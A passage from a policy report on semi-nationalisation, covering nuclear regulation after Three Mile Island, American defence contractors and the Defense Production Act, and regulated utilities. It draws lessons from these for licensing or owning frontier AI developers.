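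Reactors became more reliable. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts severe stress on the equipment. Wolak and Taylor, comparing nuclear power with finance, partly credit the institute for the industry's success in managing risk. But the NRC also tightened its rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the institute achieved alone.

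*Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes the institute's role less favourably. The NRC commissioned research in 1982 on how to judge the management of a plant, but demands for numerical proof blocked a standard. The industry also resisted inspections of its management practices, which helped create the regulatory gap that the institute filled when the NRC deferred to it in the mid-1980s.

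The institute also depended on the NRC's power to close plants. It had criticised Philadelphia Electric's management for years with little effect, and the company replaced its top executives only after the NRC shut Peach Bottom.

### Different owners under the same regulator

The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) needs the same NRC licences as a private utility. Public ownership did not stop it from putting its schedule before safety. In 1979 a safety report recommended more quality-control staff at its Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The chief of quality engineering replied, "Don't do anything that would delay fuel loading," and TVA did not complete the safety inspection (Dumaine, 1986). In 1975 a technician at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for more than seven hours.

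In July 1984 the NRC ordered TVA to carry out an improvement programme at Browns Ferry. TVA shut the plant's three reactors in March 1985. In August it shut the only other reactors it operated, the two at Sequoyah, while it rechecked whether safety equipment met the required standard, and TVA (1985) warned the NRC that components it had described as qualified in July might not be. Lochbaum (2011), in *Fission Stories #44*, puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing the shutdowns, because the NRC had been giving Browns Ferry poor ratings for years.

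TVA brought in a retired admiral, Steven White, to run its nuclear programme, and its board presented a recovery plan to the NRC commissioners. Almost six years after the shutdown, the NRC was still assessing whether one Browns Ferry reactor was ready to restart, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* (1991). Another did not restart until 2007, according to ENR's *NRC Will Rule by Month's End on TVA Nuclear Plant's Safety Status*. A faulty valve in that reactor later made Browns Ferry only the fifth American plant to receive a red citation, the NRC's most serious safety finding.

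One troubled fleet does not prove that public owners run reactors worse than private ones, and private companies ran both Three Mile Island and Peach Bottom. The case is evidence against the strongest version of Wilson and Rachal's argument that governments cannot regulate themselves, since a federal agency closely controlled whether a federal company could restart its reactors.

TVA could survive the long shutdown partly because it was public. By 1995 it owed $26 billion and had $14 billion invested in reactors that produced nothing, according to *TVA's Finances in Nuclear Meltdown* (1995), the campaign group Public Citizen's summary of a government audit. A private company in the same position might have gone bankrupt. Fear of bankruptcy might have made its managers more careful, but might also have made them fight harder to keep unsafe reactors running.

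*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) provides better statistical evidence, though on a different question. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits.

Hausman compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at unsold reactors over the same period. In a hypothetical example, incidents fall from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The estimated effect of the sale is then a fall of two incidents a year, because two of the four fewer incidents at the sold reactors are matched by the fall at the unsold ones. This method can mislead if the sold reactors would have improved faster even without the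 sale.

Safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, according to a summary published by LSE (2014). The exact size of each effect is uncertain because such events are rare, but the results were consistent across several statistical methods.

Production rose at the same time. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* associates deregulation and consolidation with a gain of 10 percentage points in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors spent fewer days out of service. Selling a reactor to an independent producer shifted much of the cost of poor performance from customers to shareholders, since the producer loses revenue whenever the reactor stops. The producer therefore has good reason to prevent the faults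 that cause stoppages.

The study shows that a stronger profit motive need not make a dangerous industry less safe when an outside regulator remains in place. It does not show that private companies run reactors more safely than the state, because the two groups it compared were both mainly private. Owners have a weaker financial incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe, because the Price–Anderson Act limits what they would have to pay.

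### Pressure on the regulator up to 2026

The NRC has always faced pressure to regulate the industry less strictly. In 1994 a consultants' report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, called the NRC's policies and practices a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, accepted that the agency might have imposed costs that the safety benefits did not justify. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces these disputes from Three Mile Island through the agency's "near-death experience" in the 1990s to the current reforms.

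The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further, setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and ordering the agency to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

Faster licensing is not necessarily less safe, since some old rules may add cost without reducing risk. But the White House is now promoting nuclear power while putting pressure on the agency that regulates it. In October 2025 the government also agreed a deal for a share of the future profits of Westinghouse, which designs reactors. Congress removed the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power in 1974, but this gives limited protection if a president can dismiss commissioners who resist.

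### How far the comparison with AI holds

People have used the nuclear comparison to support different policies for AI. Ackerman draws on it to argue for nationalisation, while OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that AI is coming under government authority, as earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses did.

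The American experience supports one part of the comparison with AI. The Atomic Energy Commission began licensing reactors before anyone could write complete safety standards, so uncertainty about AI is not a sufficient reason to delay licensing. The American experience also shows the danger of leaving uncertain judgements to an agency that also promotes the industry.

The physical differences between nuclear power and AI are more serious. Bomb material is scarce and difficult to make. The 1946 Act forbade the commission to give any applicant enough for a weapon, and required it to recall material from users who ignored safety standards. About 100 large reactors stood at known sites, where inspectors could work every day. A trained AI model, by contrast, consists of numbers, called weights, in a computer file. Once a developer publishes the file or a thief copies it, no regulator can recall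 every copy.

Grogan points out that anyone can download leading Chinese models, and that DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of them cost less than $6 million to train. That figure excludes earlier research and buying chips. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the leading closed ones. Licensing the largest developers could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, though perhaps not for long.

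The chips that train the most capable models are easier to control than the models themselves. The large data centres that house them stand at fixed sites and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find and visit them, much as they can an enrichment plant. Controlling the chips helps only while dangerous models need such data centres.

Licensing would also have to work much faster for AI, because companies release new models every few months. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire received its operating licence in 1990, after an application for a construction permit in 1973. Even Yankee Rowe, an early plant that met no public opposition, took four years.

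The commercial incentives also differ. A reactor stops earning money when it breaks down, whereas an AI model that helps someone commit a crime may keep earning money from its other users. AI companies also compete for the same customers, so they lose more by sharing safety methods than utilities with local monopolies did. They might still police one another if they expected a disaster at one company to bring strict rules for all.

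These differences make AI harder to license than nuclear power, but most of them would also limit what a government could achieve as an owner. Either a licensing agency or a state that held half of a company's shares could insist on better security, but neither could recover a model after someone had copied it. Grogan sees an advantage for the state in open weights, because a government that has its own copy can use a model without the developer's permission. That protects the government's access to the technology but does not stop others from using it.

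## Defence contractors: private firms that depend on the state

The owner of a reactor needs the American government's permission to operate. An arms manufacturer also needs the government's money, since few other customers want a nuclear submarine or a ballistic missile. This dependence is usually why people call the defence industry semi-nationalised, but a company can depend on a customer without giving it an owner's powers. Whether the term fits depends on what the government can make a contractor do.

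### Galbraith's plan to buy the contractors

John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known case for a takeover in 1969, in a New York Times article whose title called the big defence firms "really public firms". He argued that they lacked competition and privately owned capital, two basic features of private business. They had few rivals, and taxpayers had paid for much of their machinery. The government was by far their largest customer and advanced them money while they worked. Galbraith thought it made little sense to keep treating them as private.

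He proposed that the government buy out the shareholders of any firm that depended on government business beyond a certain level, according to *Aerospace*, a Time article from the period. Under this plan for full nationalisation, shareholders would exchange their shares for US government bonds, and so receive fixed interest from the Treasury instead of a claim on the company's profits. Time saw some logic in the plan, because the government could keep skilled teams of engineers together when orders were scarce.

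The economist Milton Friedman objected that losses matter as much as profits, because losses drive bad companies out of business, and pointed to the Post Office as a warning. Time added that a nationalised industry usually becomes "a political plaything". It also expected a public outcry, since some 31 million people held stock in the 100 largest contractors. Other critics preferred to give the contractors civilian work. Rohr, which made aircraft parts, had already won a $66.7 million contract to build railway cars for San Francisco.

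Another objection came from a witness who accepted Galbraith's premise. In testimony to Congress, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *50 years of state-planned technology* (2019), the witness said that high-technology industry was already nationalised in practice, but warned against making this formal. A government looking for quick savings would be tempted to abolish competition between contractors, because keeping several in business costs money at once, while the better prices and products come later and are hard to measure.

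Friedman's argument was weaker for defence than for most industries, because the government was already reluctant to let large contractors fail. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to save Lockheed. Galbraith's plan would not have removed this reluctance, and an openly public company might have found it even easier to get its losses covered. Changing the shareholders would not have changed the managers either. Burns (1969), in *Economic and Social Impact of the Defense Sector*, described a new class of executives who were often weak on marketing and cost control but knew how to negotiate with officials. They would have been just as useful to a public corporation that had to win its budget from Congress.

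### Lutnick, Lockheed and the Stimson Center

A Republican administration revived the idea in August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that there was a "monstrous discussion" about taking stakes in defence companies. He called Lockheed Martin "basically an arm of the US government" and said it got 97 per cent of its revenue from federal contracts. The company's own figure for 2024 was 73 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Sparks Rally in Defense Stocks After Ownership Comment* (2025). Lutnick left the economics of a stake to the defence secretary and his deputy, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *Defense contractors sidestep Trump chatter of partial ownership* (2025) reported that the companies avoided taking a position.

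Julia Gledhill, a researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington, replied the next day in Responsible Statecraft's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* (2025). She agreed with Lutnick that the companies depend on the state, and a few weeks later she set out a full case for public ownership in the Stimson Center's *New Visions for Grand Strategy* (2025). Her figures make Lutnick's error seem less serious. Of Lockheed's $71 billion of sales in 2024, 92 per cent went to the US government or through it to foreign governments. Most of the rest were weapons that Lockheed sold directly to foreign buyers with the State Department's approval.

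Gledhill thinks partial nationalisation is the most practical option in the United States. As a large shareholder, the government could press a contractor to invest more and to spend less on dividends, executive pay and lobbying. It could also pay several companies to develop finished prototypes and test them before choosing one, whereas contractors now compete mainly on promises. She expects public owners to be less eager than private ones to replace lost domestic orders with arms exports. History News Network's *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry* summarises an earlier proposal by Charlie Cray and Lee Drutman to turn the contractors into non-profit corporations under federal charters, so that Congress could ban them from lobbying.

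Much of this does not require ownership. The Pentagon could pay for competing prototypes and independent tests through ordinary contracts. Gledhill answers that Congress has repeatedly tried and failed to reform weapons buying, partly because contractors lobby against the reforms. But contractors would also lobby against nationalisation, probably harder. She concedes that the armed services would keep fighting for larger budgets under public ownership, and that a partial stake might give officials new ways to enrich themselves.

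William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, warned that a stake in Lockheed could lead the government to put the company's finances ahead of strategy (Libertarian Institute, *Trump Administration Considers Taking Stakes in Major US Weapons Firms*). In *August 2025 Letter*, the aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia (2025) objected to halfway arrangements in general, comparing the industry to a windmill in a storm, which is safe if its blades are fixed or spin freely but breaks if someone tries to slow them. The comparison oversimplifies, because American contractors already work under heavy state direction and France has held large minority stakes in its arms companies for decades.

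### What a dominant buyer can demand

The Pentagon decides which weapons it wants, how they must perform and how many it will buy. For a company with no other large customer, these decisions determine most of its business plan. The government also sees far more of a contractor's accounts than an ordinary customer does. On large contracts without competitive bids, the company must disclose its costs and certify that the figures are accurate. Auditors check the figures, and federal rules bar the company from charging for some expenses, such as lobbying.

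The two sides then negotiate the profit. On some development work the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fixed fee, which by law cannot exceed 15 per cent of the estimated cost for research and development or 10 per cent for most other work. Suppose a company expects a job to cost $100 million and agrees a fee of $10 million. If the job costs $150 million, the government pays $160 million and the company still earns $10 million. The company does not profit directly from the overrun, but it can use the higher cost as the starting point when it negotiates the next contract.

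Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any cost overrun. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft that it agreed to develop for the US Air Force at a fixed price. Private ownership benefits taxpayers in a case like this, because the government would have borne the loss if it had owned the company. Companies have since become more reluctant to accept fixed prices for weapons that nobody has built before.

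The Pentagon's bargaining power has also declined as its suppliers merged. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* cites an official count of 51 large prime contractors in the 1990s and five today. The number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three between 1990 and 2020, and the number building surface ships fell from eight to two. The Pentagon cannot easily punish a supplier when there is only one alternative. Compact's *Nationalize the Defense Industry* gives the example of the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, whose price rose from $25,000 in 1991 to about $400,000, far faster than inflation.

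Contractors also often keep the technical data for weapons that the public paid them to design. Maintenance accounts for about 70 per cent of what a typical weapon costs over its life, so the company that holds the data controls most of the later business. Without the data, the armed forces may be unable to repair their own equipment or hire a cheaper firm to do it, which leaves residual control with the company. The government can buy the data in the original contract, but it must foresee the need and pay while several companies are still competing.

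### Plants that the state owns and companies run

The US government owns some arms factories and has contractors operate them, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its plants after 1946. Lockheed assembles the F-35 fighter in an Air Force-owned factory in Fort Worth, and General Dynamics builds tanks in a government plant in Lima, Ohio. The nuclear weapons laboratories still work in a similar way.

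This arrangement lets the government replace the operator without losing the plant. The Army's Lake City plant in Missouri makes most of the rifle ammunition for the American armed forces. Northrop Grumman ran it until 2020, when Olin Winchester took over the same buildings and machines. If a private manufacturer had owned the plant, a regulator that revoked its licence would have stopped production, at least for a time. The government can also keep a plant open in peacetime when no private owner would find it profitable.

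Public ownership of a site has not guaranteed safe operation. Rockwell, which ran the government's Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. The FBI had raided the plant in 1989. The Energy Department, which owned the plant, wanted it to keep producing parts for nuclear weapons, and that interest conflicted with environmental law.

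### Clearances and foreign owners

A company that handles American secrets needs a security clearance for its premises, and its most senior managers need clearances too. The government therefore has something close to a veto over who runs a company that depends on classified work. It can refuse a clearance without proving that anyone has broken the law. Hart and colleagues saw this power to act on suspicion as an advantage of public ownership.

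Foreign owners face tighter limits. If a foreign company buys an American one that does classified work, the government can require the buyer to give up part of its control. Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent may keep some seats on the American company's board, but government-approved American directors must outnumber its representatives and oversee the protection of secrets. Under a stricter proxy agreement, the parent hands its votes to American citizens with security clearances, who run the business largely without it, though it keeps a say in a few major decisions such as a sale or merger.

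The foreign parent in such a case holds the shares and receives the profits but cannot direct the most sensitive work. This is semi-nationalisation in the sense of control without ownership, and the American government paid nothing for it. However, the approved directors are there only to keep secrets from the parent, and have no duty to lower prices or speed up deliveries.

### British golden shares

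Britain achieves some of the same ends through company law. It kept a golden share in British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, when it sold its last ordinary shares in 1985. It also took over Rolls-Royce after the company went bankrupt in 1971 while developing an engine for a Lockheed airliner, and kept a golden share when it sold the company in 1987.

The government's share in BAE lets it block changes to certain rules in the company's constitution. Under these rules, no foreign investor may hold more than 15 per cent of the votes, and the chief executive and most directors must be British. The share gives the government no dividend and no part in ordinary business decisions. At Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, the government's special rights mainly concern the nuclear business.

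Becht, Mejino-Lopez and Wolf (2026), in *Who controls the defence industry*, measured how common such powers are. They used a language model, supplemented by hand coding, to extract information on more than 100 of the world's largest arms companies from annual reports and similar documents for 2023 and 2024. They then scored each company from 0 to 100 on the state's votes, vetoes and right to appoint directors.

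| Company | State's share of the equity | Score for formal state control |
|---|---|---|
| Thales (France) | 26.6% | 75 |
| Safran (France) | 11.6% | 75 |
| Airbus (France, Germany and Spain) | 25.7% | 66.7 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 30.2% | 50 |
| BAE Systems (Britain) | 0% | 33.3 |
| Rolls-Royce (Britain) | 0% | 4.2 |
| Lockheed Martin (United States) | 0% | About 0 |

The size of the state's stake is a poor predictor of its score. France's stake in Safran is less than half its stake in Thales, but it scores the same in both because it has similar special rights. French law also gives extra votes to long-held shares, so the state's 11.6 per cent stake in Safran carries 18.2 per cent of the votes. The British government has no ordinary shares in BAE but scores higher there than a passive shareholder would.

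Lockheed scores zero because the index counts only formal rights inside the company. Washington influences Lockheed through contracts, clearances and export controls, which Becht and colleagues treat as the American way of getting similar results. They find that formal rights matter most when a company operates outside its home country, where the state's own regulators have no authority.

Britain and the United States share control of BAE in this way. Britain limits who may own the parent company, while the United States requires approved directors and barriers to information at BAE's large American subsidiary. Neither government owns ordinary shares in BAE.

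European Union law restricts golden shares. The Court of Justice struck down several of them under the rules on the free movement of capital, including Britain's in the airport operator BAA in 2003, though EU treaties make allowances for arms production. Britain has since left the EU, and a 2021 law lets its ministers block the takeover of any company on national security grounds. That law provides much of the protection of a golden share, but a golden share still adds the rules on directors and saves ministers from having to argue each case afresh.

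### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act gives the American president powers over companies even if the state owns no shares in them and has no contract with them. Congress passed it in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The original Act had seven titles, which included powers to requisition property and control prices and wages. Congress let four titles lapse in the 1950s and has repeatedly renewed most of the remaining three, each time for a limited period.

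Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business. When the government gives a contract a priority rating, the company must accept it and fill it before unrated orders, and its suppliers must do the same. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, mostly without dispute. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, but can control their distribution in the civilian market only after finding that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Deliberately disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is only $10,000.

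The Act also protects companies from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delayed to fill a rated order. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because the government wanted military work done first. A federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that the protection could cover delays caused by informal government requests as well as by formal ratings.

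Under Title III, the government can help companies expand by making or guaranteeing loans, promising to buy a product before anyone has made it, or installing its own equipment in a private factory. This is useful when a supplier would otherwise refuse to build a factory for fear that orders will stop.

Title VII contains several powers that have little to do with production. The president can demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial strength, and this power was the basis for Biden's reporting rule on AI models. Competitors can make government-approved agreements that receive some protection from antitrust law. The title is also the legal basis for the committee that reviews foreign investment, through which a president can block a takeover.

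It is unclear how far Title I of the Defense Production Act can change what a company makes. It clearly allows the government to have its orders for an existing product filled first. It does not clearly allow the government to order a company to design a new product, or to supply an existing one on terms that the company offers nobody else. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. The government can argue that the Act is broader than those rules, since it provides for allocating services and facilities in whatever way national defence requires. Courts have decided few cases on this, because most contractors want the orders. The question became pressing in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

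### The limit on seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared a weapons shortage and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to stay on and run the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

The Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize property in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act allowed some requisitions at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the Act's conditions. In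 a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. After the ruling, the workers went on strike for 53 days.

The case limits the president more than it limits the state. Congress can still authorise a seizure if the government pays fair compensation, and it has done so. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. A president seeking to take over a company merely because its products were dangerous would need different authority.

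### Late weapons and powerful lobbies

These instruments have kept a large industry under private ownership while directing most of its work to the state's purposes. They have also given the United States some of the most advanced weapons in the world, but they have been much less successful at controlling costs and schedules.

The government planned in 2026 to spend more than $2.4 trillion on developing and buying its most expensive weapons, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit for Congress. The average time to deliver a usable weapon had risen to over 12 years across 104 major programmes. That figure is the whole development time, not the delay, so the headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is misleading. The audit also found that some programmes had postponed important stages of work without changing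 their delivery dates, which suggests that more delays will follow.

Costs have risen too. The Sentinel, a new intercontinental missile, has exceeded its original budget by more than 80 per cent. In its 2025 audit, GAO recorded a one-year cost increase of $941 million for one class of Navy refuelling ships. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concluded that the costliest programmes have wasted billions of dollars since 1990 and often failed to deliver anything that soldiers could use.

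Private ownership is only part of the explanation. The government chooses the requirements, often changes them, and starts building weapons before the technology is ready. GAO's main remedy in 2026 was to require mature technology from the start, which the Pentagon can do as a customer. If Lockheed were nationalised, the same officials would still set its requirements.

Lobbying is a stronger argument for ownership. The campaign-finance group OpenSecrets, whose figures Gledhill uses, found that the arms industry spent nearly $150 million on lobbying in 2024 and employed 950 lobbyists, 62 per cent of them former government employees. The industry also gave about $43 million to political campaigns during the 2024 election cycle. These sums are small beside the $2.4 trillion that the Pentagon paid private contractors between 2020 and 2024, and they do not show how many decisions the lobbyists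 changed. Members of Congress also defend weapons factories because their constituents work there, and would presumably still do so if the state owned the factories.

Gledhill reports that contractors have attacked the independence of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, whose findings can lead Congress to cancel a programme. In their theory of ownership, Hart and colleagues were willing to leave weapons to private firms because the government could test what it bought. If companies can weaken the tests, contracts protect the public less than the theory assumes.

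### Control over pay and a stake in missiles

In January 2026 President Trump tried to take over another decision that belongs to a company's owner, how to use its profits. Contractors had increased the cash they paid to shareholders by 73 per cent between the 2000s and the 2010s, while spending less on research and new equipment. Trump ordered the Pentagon to identify companies that were performing badly on their contracts while paying dividends or buying back their own shares. Such a company would have 15 days to propose a remedy. If the Pentagon was not satisfied, it could use its rights under existing contracts or the Defense Production Act.

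The order also called for new contract terms that would bar buybacks and dividends during periods of poor performance and tie executives' bonuses to deliveries and production instead of short-term financial results. Steven Grundman of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told CNN that such limits would be unprecedented. The government would gain a power that a minority shareholder normally lacks, without buying any shares. But the limits work mainly through new contracts, and a company that is the only possible supplier can ask for a higher price in return. The Pentagon may also hesitate to punish such a company.

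The same month, the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business, which makes rocket motors for the Patriot, Tomahawk and other missiles. L3Harris planned to list the business on the stock market in the second half of 2026 while keeping control of it, and the government's investment would then convert into ordinary shares. Unlike most other federal stakes taken since 2025, this one was in a company whose main product the Pentagon also buys, directly or through other contractors.

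The investment had a reasonable purpose. The United States needed more rocket motors than its few suppliers could make, and building a new factory is risky when a future Congress may cut the orders. But a promise to buy the motors for many years, or a loan under Title III, could have reduced the same risk. Owning shares also gives the taxpayer a chance of profit and the Pentagon a reason to prefer L3Harris to its rivals.

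Government stakes in suppliers are also poor protection against high prices. If the government owned a fifth of a supplier and overpaid it by $100 million, the government's stake would rise in value by at most about $20 million, and the other owners would keep the rest.

### Where the state's control stops

Galbraith was right that the largest contractors are not private companies in the ordinary sense. The American government decides most of what Lockheed makes, inspects its costs, clears its managers and must approve its arms sales abroad. These powers make the weapons business semi-nationalised by this report's definition. Shareholders still choose the directors and, unless the 2026 order changes this, decide what to do with the profits.

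The state's control weakens sharply once a contractor sells ordinary goods to other customers. Boeing was one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Despite decades of military contracts with Boeing, the Pentagon had no say in the design of the airliner's flight-control software. The civilian regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for overseeing it, but had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

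Even state property can serve private customers with little public control. The Army has allowed the companies that run its Lake City plant to make rifle ammunition to sell to civilians. The New York Times reported in 2023 that killers had used rounds from the plant in several mass shootings. The Army could restrict these sales through its contract, but has tolerated them partly because they keep the plant busy and its workers skilled between wars.

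Military contracts would therefore give a government much less control over a company such as Palantir than over Lockheed. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, earned 45 per cent of its $2.9 billion revenue from commercial customers in 2024. A frontier AI company with millions of private users is even less like Galbraith's public firm. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a model that does not meet its requirements, but the government would need a law that applies to every sale to protect the company's other customers and the people those customers might harm.

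## Electricity, telephones and water: private monopolies under public control

A household that wants running water usually has only one possible supplier, so it lacks the bargaining power that the Pentagon has over Lockheed as the buyer of most of what Lockheed sells. Many governments have left utility monopolies in private hands but set their prices, approved their investments and required them to serve everyone in their territory.

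### Control over the use of private property

The American legal basis for this kind of control comes from a dispute over what Chicago's grain elevators could charge. In the 1870s much of the Midwest's grain passed through these elevators, and the nine firms that controlled them agreed on prices. Illinois set a maximum charge. Ira Munn, an elevator owner, argued that the state had deprived him of property without due process of law.

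In March 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the Illinois law in *Munn v. Illinois* by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed a principle from a seventeenth-century English judge, that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. An owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it for as long as that use continues. The Illinois law left the elevators in private hands and limited only what their owners could charge.

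Courts later required regulators to let companies earn a fair return, since a very low price could amount to confiscation. They also used Waite's phrase to strike down price controls on businesses they thought too ordinary, such as the resale of theatre tickets. The Supreme Court dropped that distinction in 1934, when it upheld New York's control of milk prices and said there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest. Since then, American legislatures have been able to control prices even in industries with many competitors.

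### How a regulator sets the price

The traditional formula is:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested).

Suppose an electricity company spends $60 million a year on fuel, wages, depreciation and other operating costs. It has $500 million invested in power stations and lines, and the regulator permits a return of 8 per cent on that investment, or $40 million a year. The company may then collect $100 million a year. If it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

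The regulator checks the company's costs and decides which investments it may earn a return on. If the regulator excludes a $50 million power station that nobody needed, the company loses $4 million a year in permitted returns.

American electricity companies helped create this system. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, called for state regulation in 1898, when city politicians were granting licences to rival firms. New York and Wisconsin set up the first strong state commissions in 1907. Regulation gave the companies exclusive territories and made it easier for them to borrow, which supports George Stigler's view that established firms often want to be regulated.

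### Why the formula rewards building

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that the formula can encourage a company to invest too much. Let K be the company's capital, L its labour and R(K, L) its revenue. Labour costs w a unit. Investors require a return of r on each dollar of capital, and the regulator permits a higher return, s. The company must keep within the limit

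R(K, L) − wL ≤ sK.

Its profit, after giving investors the return they require, is R(K, L) − wL − rK. If the limit is binding, R(K, L) − wL equals sK, so the profit is

(s − r)K.

The company can increase this profit only by using more capital. To find its best choice of capital and labour, let μ be the extra profit it would make if the regulator allowed it one more dollar of income. This lies between 0 and 1. The company maximises

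R − wL − rK − μ(R − wL − sK),

which gives two conditions:

- R_L = w
- R_K = r − μ(s − r)/(1 − μ)

An unregulated company would invest until the extra revenue from a little more capital fell to the cost of that capital. The regulated company keeps investing past that point, as if capital were cheaper than it is, so it produces its output at more than the lowest possible cost.

In the electricity example, suppose investors require a return of only 6 per cent. The company can prevent power cuts by spending $5 million a year on repairs or by building a $100 million line. Ignoring wear, financing the line costs $6 million a year, so repairs are cheaper. But customers would pay $8 million a year for the line, giving shareholders $2 million a year more than they require, while the repairs would earn them nothing.

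In the model, the company uses more capital as the permitted return, s, is lowered towards the cost of capital, r. If the two are equal, the company has no reason to choose the cheapest method.

Later tests gave mixed results. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four studies from the 1970s, by Courville, Spann, Petersen and Cowing, that found over-investment by electricity companies. William Boyes found none in 1976. The results may differ partly because the model assumes a regulator who constantly holds the return at s. In practice, prices often stay fixed for years, and a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next review. Shareholders can also lose money on new investment. In the 1980s American regulators refused to let utilities charge customers for billions of dollars spent on nuclear plants.

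The British water regulator, Ofwat, changed its rules to counter the bias. It had set separate allowances for capital and operating costs, and became concerned that companies preferred "pouring concrete" to cheaper solutions. In 2014 it introduced a single allowance for total spending, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025).

### The American telephone system under four regimes

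After Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies began competing with the Bell network, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. Rival networks often did not connect, so some businesses paid for service from two. AT&T, which owned the Bell network, bought many competitors, and its president, Theodore Vail, accepted state regulation in exchange for a single national system.

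In August 1918 the federal government took control of the telephone network as a wartime measure and put the Post Office in charge. The government compensated AT&T's shareholders, who kept their shares, and the company's managers kept running the network. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who favoured public ownership, introduced a charge for new connections and raised long-distance rates. When state regulators objected, the Supreme Court ruled that he could override them. In April 1919 telephone operators across New England went on strike after long delays over their pay, and won a rise within a week. The government returned the network at the end of July.

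A single year of wartime inflation is a poor test of state control. Still, the government used its new power to raise prices, understandably, since it had promised to compensate the company and would have to cover any shortfall. It also left the same managers in place, so there was little reason to expect better service.

AT&T was a regulated private monopoly for more than sixty years. State commissions set local rates, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) supervised calls between states. About nine in ten American homes had a telephone by 1970, and AT&T's laboratories had invented the transistor. But AT&T bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, so regulators found it hard to judge the true cost. AT&T also stopped customers from attaching other companies' devices to its network until the FCC intervened in 1968.

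Averch and Johnson applied their model to the telephone industry. They argued that a regulated company might enter another regulated market at a loss, because the extra capital would raise its permitted profit elsewhere, and that this could drive out competitors with lower costs. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of using its control of local networks to keep rivals out of long-distance calls and equipment. Under a settlement, AT&T's local companies became seven independent regional firms on 1 January 1984. Local bills rose, while long-distance prices fell, partly because long-distance callers paid less of the cost of local service.

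The break-up was as drastic as anything a controlling shareholder could have ordered, but the government owned no shares and used antitrust law instead. It took nearly ten years from the start of the lawsuit.

### Water in England

Margaret Thatcher's government sold the ten regional water authorities of England and Wales in 1989, after writing off about £5 billion of their debts. It kept a golden share in each company that stopped anyone from controlling more than 15 per cent of the votes. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim report* reports that the government let these shares lapse in 1995, and that by 2008 seven of the ten companies had left the stock market, most of them bought by foreign utilities or investment funds.

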